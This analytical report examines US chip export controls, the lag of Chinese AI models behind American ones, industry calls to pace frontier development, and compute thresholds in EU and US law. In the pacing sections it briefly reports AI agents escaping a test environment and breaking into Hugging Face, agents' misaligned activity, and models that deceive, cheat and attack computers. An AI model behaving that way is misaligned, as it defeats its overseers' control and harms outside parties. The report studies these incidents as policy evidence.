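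Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek as proof that developers can improve algorithms instead of buying better chips, and predicts that export controls alone will largely fail. CSIS blames DeepSeek's success on the badly drafted 2022 rule, which let Nvidia sell the H800 in China for a year. Officials had expected that rule to limit Chinese buyers to the V100, a chip from 2017. CSIS has the better argument about R1, because R1 was trained on nearly the best chips in the world and so can't show what a developer could do without them.

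DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also thought chips mattered. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that money had never been the company's problem but the bans on advanced chips were. He said this before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so he wasn't explaining away a disappointment. But DeepSeek had a rich parent company, and Brookings reports that Chinese start-ups in general are short of both chips and capital. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu also named the controls as a constraint in January 2026, although an analyst suggested they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips.

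Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about four times as many as R1. Of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5, then five weeks old, on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the gap with the United States could narrow to weeks (Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model through distillation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

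There is no firm public evidence about which chips Moonshot used to train K3. Nvidia lists its Blackwell chips as the supported hardware, but only for running the model, and the documents about Moonshot renting banned B300s inside China are disputed. If Moonshot trained K3 on smuggled or rented Blackwells, then the controls leak. If it used Huawei chips, the controls may matter less than their supporters think, even when they don't leak.

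K3 is also weaker evidence than R1 that good models can be cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, did not price its model below American ones. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

### The gap in months

To measure a lag, researchers first need to put models on a common scale, although different models have taken different tests. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with a similar method borrowed from school examinations. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

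chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the ability of today's best Chinese model.

By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. The lag changes in jumps because developers release models only every few months. In July 2025 an Alibaba model scored 145.3, just above the 144.0 of a Google model released four months earlier. In December DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6. The most recent American record-holder it beat was the same Google model, so the lag grew to eight months, although Chinese models had not got noticeably worse.

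CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro that spring and estimated that it was eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be only two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it picked its tests before seeing the results and included some that no outside developer could have trained for. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, Zhipu's newest model, matched an American model released six months earlier.

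| Chinese model | Released | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI's | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI's | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch AI's index (estimate by scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index (estimate by scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The first three rows suggest that China is catching up quickly, but they come from two different sets of tests. The estimate for K3 was also preliminary, and its 90 per cent range covers 4.3 points on Epoch AI's index, which the American frontier takes nearly four months to gain. The last row is so much lower because Artificial Analysis, a testing company, gives more than half the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is particularly good.

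K3 does much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models took complete control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Hacking ability may be a better measure than a general index for judging a control meant to reduce military danger.

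### Why percentage gaps shrink

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, measures the performance gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Its figure was 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The figure fell to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September (China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)). Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was much higher, so these percentages depend heavily on the tests used.

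Gaps in benchmark scores also shrink as models approach full marks, which is called saturation. Suppose a Chinese model is always one unit of ability behind an American one in the equation above, and both gain a unit every six months. The lag then stays at six months.

| | American score | Chinese score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| After 18 months | 95% | 88% | 7 |
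| After 30 months | 99% | 98% | 1 |

Mathematics scores alone would not have shown the gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in CAISI's results. On three school mathematics competitions, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3 per cent and Mythos Preview 97.4. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figures appear to come from LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace old questions with new ones. That slows saturation, so some of the fall from 9 per cent to 3 per cent is probably real progress. But nobody can convert the fall into months without knowing how difficult the questions were.

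### Models that stay in the laboratory

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but the strongest American models may be unavailable to outsiders for months. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The company gave it to selected partners on 7 April and released Fable 5, which is about as capable, to the public on 9 June. If a Chinese model reaches that level on 9 December, it will be six months behind Anthropic's public release but nine and a half months behind what Anthropic had internally.

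Chinese developers also test models before release, so only the difference between the two countries' delays should be added to the American lead. If Moonshot holds a model for one month and Anthropic holds one for three and a half, public release dates understate the lead by two and a half months. scaling01 thinks that American developers test for longer and that legal uncertainty has led them to hold back their best models. This would make Chinese models appear to catch up even if laboratories in both countries were progressing at the same speed.

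Another way to measure the lag is to estimate how long Chinese labs will take to reach the current American level. Extrapolating from current trends, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release. That is about twice K3's lag by the backward-looking method. An evaluator who compares forecasts made with one method to results measured with the other will mistake the difference in method for a change in the lag.

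### From compute to months

The compute gap gives a rough idea of how long the lag should be. What matters is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose that American developers have k times as much as Chinese ones, and that it grows by a factor of g each year on both sides. Chinese developers will reach today's American level after t years, when g^t = k, so:

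lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, g is 4 × 3 = 12. With the estimated ratio of 10 to 1 for the top developers, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The uncertainty range for that ratio is 6 to 18, which gives a lag of 9 to 14 months.

Epoch AI's estimates from early 2025, which CSIS cites, were 4.6 for compute and 3 for algorithms. These make g 13.8 and hardly change the answer. Epoch AI's newer figures might change it a lot. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning (Epoch AI). If a g of 12 describes the slower pace, and every point takes the same multiple of effective compute, the lag shrinks in proportion:

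11 × 6 ÷ 14 ≈ 5 months

| Compute ratio (k) | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 13.8 | Lag at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 18 | 14 months | 13 months | 6 months |

The last column is speculative, because reasoning was a new technique and may not have worked like a steady increase in effective compute. Most of the observed lags are five to eight months, which is between the last column and the other two. Whether Chinese developers are doing surprisingly well for their compute depends on which pace is right.

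The formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms, increase their compute at the same rate and use the same share of it for training. It also assumes that effective compute determines capability, which is only roughly true. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much training compute as R1, yet the two scored about the same, though R1 had the advantage of reasoning and that version of Grok 3 did not. Google has far more compute than any Chinese developer, but scaling01 found it behind the leading Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index in July.

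The same formula gives the part of the lag that the controls caused. If they multiplied the compute gap by m, then they added:

ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years

The estimates of m discussed earlier were 1.6 and 2.9. With a g of 12, the controls added between two and five months to the lag, and at the faster pace only one or two. That is much less than the years some supporters expected. K3 could therefore arrive five months behind the American models even if the controls had their full estimated effect. Observed lags vary by several months from one model to the next, which is enough to hide the whole effect.

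### What else could shorten the lag

If g is 12, a compute ratio of about 4 to 1 would produce a seven-month lag. If the true ratio is 10 to 1, something has made up for a factor of more than two. Delayed American releases could account for part of this, because they make the public lag shorter than the real one.

Undercounted chips are unlikely to account for the rest. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the national ratio from about 11 to 8, which shortens the predicted lag by only a month and a half. The top developers' ratio would fall to 4 only if Chinese developers had more than twice the compute that researchers think they have, and a ratio of 4 is outside the estimated range. Smuggling could still matter a great deal to one company if it received most of the missing chips.

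American officials favour distillation as the explanation. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of that model's training without paying for the compute. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). CyberScoop reported that the agencies called it the core of these companies' strategy. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

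There is good evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Just Security. Reuters later found signs of distillation in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a legitimate and widely accepted industry technique, but that argument does not bear on whether Chinese companies do it.

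How much it helps is much less clear. If each of those 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. But developers use far less data in the final stages of training, so a small amount of very good data could make a large difference there. American developers also have a commercial reason to blame theft for their rivals' success.

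The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking may be a sign of distillation. The public versions of American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, so a company copying their answers would learn less about hacking than about ordinary programming. But GLM-5.2's hacking matched an American model from February 2026, while its overall ability matched one from December 2025. The agencies accused its developer of distillation too, so an uneven profile is weak evidence of it.

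Efficiency is a better-supported explanation for R1. Researchers at American universities reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, and CSIS considers several of its techniques new. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who says that a shortage of chips led Chinese developers to cut the calculations in one compute-heavy part of a model by a factor of ten. If so, the controls caused some of the progress that partly offset them. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies with more chips can use them too. That raises both sides' effective compute and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

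Chinese developers also benefit from American research, and even from knowing that something is possible. Suppose an American company tries ten ideas before one works, then publishes the one that worked. A Chinese company can test that idea with a tenth of the compute. As with Soviet copying of Western chips, this would help the Chinese company stay close behind but not overtake.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

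The explanations have different implications for the controls. For example, Chinese developers might be six months behind with neither controls nor distillation. If the controls add four months and distillation removes three, the observed lag is seven months. If the developers would have distilled just as much with plenty of chips, the lag without controls would have been three months, so the controls added four. If they distilled only because they lacked chips, the lag without controls would have been six months, so the controls added one.

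To tell these cases apart, an evaluator could check whether companies with more chips distil less. American developers hold the best records, because they can see which accounts sent which requests, and when. If suspicious requests increased soon after each tightening of the chip rules, that would suggest the chip shortage was driving distillation.

Researchers could measure how much distillation helps by training two copies of the same model, one of them with a few million answers from a stronger model, and comparing their scores on private tests. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a gain of 3.5 points would equal three months of progress.

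Models that American developers keep private offer another test, because outsiders can't distil a model without access to it. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, it should slow while the best American models stay private and speed up a few months after each public release. If it depends more on efficiency, American release dates should matter much less.

Testing the chip explanation requires knowing how much compute a model took to train. For most language models, a simple estimate is enough:

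training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of tokens

DeepSeek disclosed that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 3.4 × 10^24. Nobody can check K3 in the same way, because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it was trained on. If Moonshot published that figure, outsiders could work out roughly how many chips the company needed and compare that with the number it could have obtained legally.

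## Does a longer lead make AI safer?

By the estimates above, the chip controls added one to five months to Chinese models' lag behind American ones. That alone doesn't show that the controls make AI safer, though supporters often conclude that it does. A control can slow China without delaying dangerous AI worldwide, and even a worldwide delay doesn't necessarily lower the risk of a disaster.

Suppose that without a chip control, an American developer would build a model able to shut down power grids in month 24, and a Chinese developer would build one in month 30. The control delays the Chinese model to month 34. It also leaves more chips for American buyers, which can happen whenever chips are scarce, so the American model arrives in month 23. The American lead grows from six months to eleven, but the first dangerous model appears a month sooner. Whether the risk falls depends largely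 on what the American developer does with its eleven months.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, IFP reports. Pacing means deliberately developing the most advanced AI more slowly than possible. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called on the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

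He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to see the failures that matter. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack other computers, so researchers can study those failures and try to fix them. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for that work.

Chip controls are meant to let the United States slow its AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Rhodium Group, the reasoning is that if fast development is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down too.

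The controls are estimated to contribute much less time than he wants. Even the whole American lead, which has averaged about seven months, is shorter than a year. Most of the extra time would have to come from American companies slowing down, which they could sustain only if China also slowed or took a long time to catch up.

### Turning compute into research speed

Parrack, of the research group Forethought, thinks the United States could afford to slow down because its real advantage is in compute, not in months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Speed rises by less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His figures are close to a square-root rule:

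research speed ratio ≈ √(compute ratio) = √3.5 ≈ 1.9

By this rule, the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed with 29 per cent of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and have 43 per cent of its compute left for safety and security. The compute ratio of 3.5 to 1 may be cautious, since the ratio between the two countries' top five developers is about 10 to 1.

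A laboratory working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones would gain almost 11 months of Chinese progress every year. The lag has not grown at that rate since 2023, which is a reason for doubt. One explanation may be that AI has only recently begun to speed up research much. Another is that Chinese developers learn from American ones, which the square-root rule ignores.

Parrack also thinks that racing wastes more time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it might have avoided some of them by working at a steadier pace. He warns that a foreign government could erase the lead overnight by stealing a model, so he wants laboratories to use part of that time to work on security.

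### The gap if American developers slowed

The current gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence of how long a slower American industry could stay ahead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American companies, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and the use of American models to help build Chinese ones.

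Suppose American models are 7 points ahead on some scale and both countries gain 12 points a year. American developers then halve their pace to 6 points a year. If none of China's progress comes from copying American models, China continues to gain 12 points a year and closes the gap in 14 months. If 5 of the 12 points come from copying, and that contribution also halves, China gains 9.5 points a year and closes the gap in two years.

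For this calculation, though, smuggled chips belong with the homegrown part. They would work just as well if American laboratories slowed down, whereas distillation would yield less because there would be fewer new abilities to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Chinese use of American models' output as partly a response to the chip shortage. Tighter chip controls could therefore shrink the homegrown part and enlarge the US-derived one.

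### Spending the lead on speed

A company decides how long to test a model by looking at its nearest competitor, which for the leading American developers is usually another American company. If a company is seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only one month ahead of an American one, delaying a model by three months would put it behind the American competitor, however strict the chip controls are. The controls give it time it can use only if the other American companies slow down too. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination among them, though he says some of it is legally difficult without government support.

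In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed could preserve its position. The proposal may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to prefer commitments that outsiders can check, such as Anthropic's decision to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

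The more serious problem for the controls is that the worst known incidents happened at American companies. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Denying chips to China could not have prevented any of them. Chip controls restrain the companies in second place but not the leader, which matters if the main danger is losing control of the most advanced system. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) goes further and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

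### Rivalry and agreement

Controls might also increase the danger by making China less willing to cooperate. Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls but argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. By contrast, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, argues that defending the American lead in compute makes China more likely to engage on safety.

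In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) think China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. They want the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. If that meant threatening tighter chip controls, the aim would be to pressure China into a deal rather than to deny it chips. These aims conflict because a threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would spare it the punishment, so a government determined to keep every chip control in place has less to offer.

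Evidence on this is limited so far. The White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, four years into the chip controls, so the controls have not prevented all cooperation. But China would give up far less by agreeing to a hotline than by limiting its AI development. A better test began in November, when the United States restricted chip rental a few days before President Trump was to leave for a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. If China stops using the hotline or ends safety talks and cites the rule, that would support the critics. Continued talks would be weaker evidence against them, because the talks might have gone further without the rule.

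### If no breakthrough is near

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that strict controls make sense mainly if superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, is close. A delay of a few years could then let American companies reach it first and gain a permanent advantage. Otherwise, the controls mostly deprive American companies of Chinese customers. The article, published in February, argued that AI progress had plateaued.

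That premise is out of date. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps it has seen in AI's hacking ability, and Amodei says a drastic acceleration began in the summer, driven by AI's growing role in building new AI. The conditional argument still holds, though, because fast progress need not give the leader a decisive advantage. Rhodium Group sees the central disagreement as whether the leader would pull away for good if AI systems began to build their successors without human help, or whether the effects would spread gradually. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, argues that the AI race has no finish line and doubts that a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a conflict.

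The safety case for a longer lead requires fewer assumptions than the strategic case, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence being near. A model that can hack into hospitals is dangerous either way, and a few months' warning could help hospitals prepare. But the safety case is a weaker argument for strict controls, because the benefit is a series of short delays rather than a permanent advantage.

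### The lag in dangerous capabilities

To test whether the controls work against this kind of risk, evaluators should measure dangerous abilities separately from general ones and record when the dangerous ones appear in open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, including criminals, and their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, a control that slows Chinese developers may also delay misuse in the rest of the world.

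In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It described the gap as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's hacking index to measure a newer model, GLM-5.3.

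| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI's 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| Average progress through AISI's simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| First complete attack on that network | Kimi K3 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The fourth row shows the time between the April report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack and K3's release in July. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. The lag is therefore much shorter when based on first success than when based on reliable success. Defenders may care about first success because an attacker can try repeatedly. However, the simulated network had no staff or software trying to stop the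 intruder.

The controls may have added one to five months to the general lag. Nobody has directly estimated their effect on the lag in hacking, but if it was the same, the controls account for anywhere from a small part to most of the defenders' preparation time.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the American frontier, one should break into the network by about July 2027. If it takes much longer, defenders will have gained time, though not necessarily because of the controls.

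Evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI. In the test, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind two leading American models on biological tasks and refused none of the tasks that could help with both medicine and weapons. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. "A few months" is too vague to use as a baseline. A short lag also helps less in biology, because developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than repairing software.

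### What developers did with their margin

American developers have delayed or withheld some models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account.

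None of this shows that a lead over China caused the caution. OpenAI's pauses were forced on it, and Karpf describes the company as losing at the time to Anthropic, its nearest competitor. Cancelling a release also may not slow development, because the company can still use the model to build the next one and keeps the compute that customers would have used.

Better evidence would come from the companies' internal records. For each model, an evaluator would want the date training finished, the date of release, the compute and staff assigned to safety in between, and how far behind the company believed its competitors were. If developers tested for longer when they believed they were further ahead, a longer lead probably makes AI somewhat safer. The evaluator should exclude delays required by law, since those would have happened even without a lead.

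## Compute thresholds in Europe and the United States

Laws that could make developers take more time over a model are in force in the European Union and California, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each law uses a compute threshold to determine which developers have duties, and any slowing comes from those duties. A law can therefore fail because the threshold covers the wrong models or because the duties don't change what the covered companies do.

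### What each law requires

| Law | Line in FLOP | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Report training runs and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
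| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Register, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about (text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

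For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from AI developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. Both states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company tests for serious dangers and what it will do if it finds one.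 In New York, these developers must also have yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A start-up with revenue of $400 million could therefore train a model above the compute threshold without having to publish a framework, although it would still have to report incidents.

New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and California requires them within 15 days. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives New York's maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, a fifteenth of the EU's maximum rate.

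Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three state laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

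The delay these laws cause, averaged over many models, is roughly:

average delay = time the duties add + chance of a serious finding × delay after it

Suppose paperwork and tests add one week to every model, and one model in twenty has a problem that takes 20 weeks to fix. The average delay is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 weeks. Nineteen of every twenty models would be only a week late, so an evaluator who looked at a typical model would miss half the average delay.

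A proposed successor to the New York law would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### False alarms and misses

A compute threshold is a classifier that sorts models into those that need scrutiny and those that don't. Its mistakes are either false alarms, which are harmless models above the threshold, or misses, which are dangerous models below it. In this invented example, developers release 200 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous.

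| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line | 8 | 32 |
| Below the line | 2 | 158 |

The threshold covers 80 per cent of the dangerous models, but only 20 per cent of the models it covers are dangerous. Suppose lawmakers raise the threshold tenfold, so that only 12 models are above it, 6 of them dangerous. Half of the covered models are now dangerous, but the number of dangerous models missed has doubled from 2 to 4.

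The lower line gives 32 false alarms and 2 misses, and the higher one gives 6 false alarms and 4 misses, so the lower line is better if a miss is more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm. That is likely if a false alarm means some unnecessary tests and a miss means that nobody looks for a dangerous ability until someone uses it.

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter. It is acceptable for this filter to flag many harmless models, because later tests will clear them.

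The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because small models keep outperforming larger, older ones. A fixed threshold would therefore soon select the wrong models. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

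Much of this is compatible with Heim and Koessler's position, since they never proposed compute as a measure of risk. The disagreement is about dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Nobody is required to test those models, so no later test corrects the error, whereas later tests can clear a harmless model that the threshold flagged.

Nobody can fill in the table with real models, because there is no agreed list of dangerous ones. But one pair of models shows that the EU's threshold has already misclassified a model. DeepSeek's R1 was roughly as capable as the best American models of mid-2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, but DeepSeek trained its base model, V3, with a third of the compute at which the European duties begin. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold and about eleven times as much as V3. If GPT-4o was dangerous enough to need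 scrutiny, then R1 probably was too and should have been covered, while if R1 was harmless, GPT-4o probably didn't need to be covered.

The estimate for GPT-4o is rough, but it is still well above the threshold when divided by 2.2, the average error of Epoch AI's method. The Commission could have corrected the mistake by designating R1, but officials would first have had to notice the model some other way, such as from its test scores. A compute threshold is supposed to save them that work.

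### Counting the models above the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of April 2025, and two had passed 10^26. That paper and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) both forecast rapid growth in these counts.

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Forecaster |
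|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 per cent intervals, while Epoch AI's run from the median of a conservative scenario to the median of an aggressive one. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database leaves out many smaller models, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for the European threshold. But not every model counted would be subject to the law. Kumar and Manning point out that the AI Act does not apply to a model available only in China, for instance, and may not apply to video generators.

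Epoch AI's first forecast is due for checking next month. Checking it will be harder than it was to make, because fewer developers now disclose their training compute. A comment under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* shows how outsiders manage without disclosure. It assumes that a leading developer can train on chips with a combined top speed of 4 × 10^20 operations per second, for three months, at 40 per cent of that speed:

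4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The commenter considered an estimate of about 10^27 reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos. The largest run in Epoch AI's data in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. If the comment is right, the best models are at about 100 times the European threshold and 10 times the American ones.

Kumar and Manning also tried a line that moves with the frontier and catches every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for such a line is a steady 14 to 16 models a year until 2028, which a small office could handle. But the line would lose its connection to any particular danger, as the American limits on computer exports did in the 1990s. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a new model with as much compute as today's largest would fall below the line after:

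ln(10) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years

By then the model would be cheaper to train, so more developers could build one, and none of them would have any duties.

### How models slip below it

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train today will take less than 10^25 about 15 months from now. It would have the same abilities, but the law would no longer presume that it was risky.

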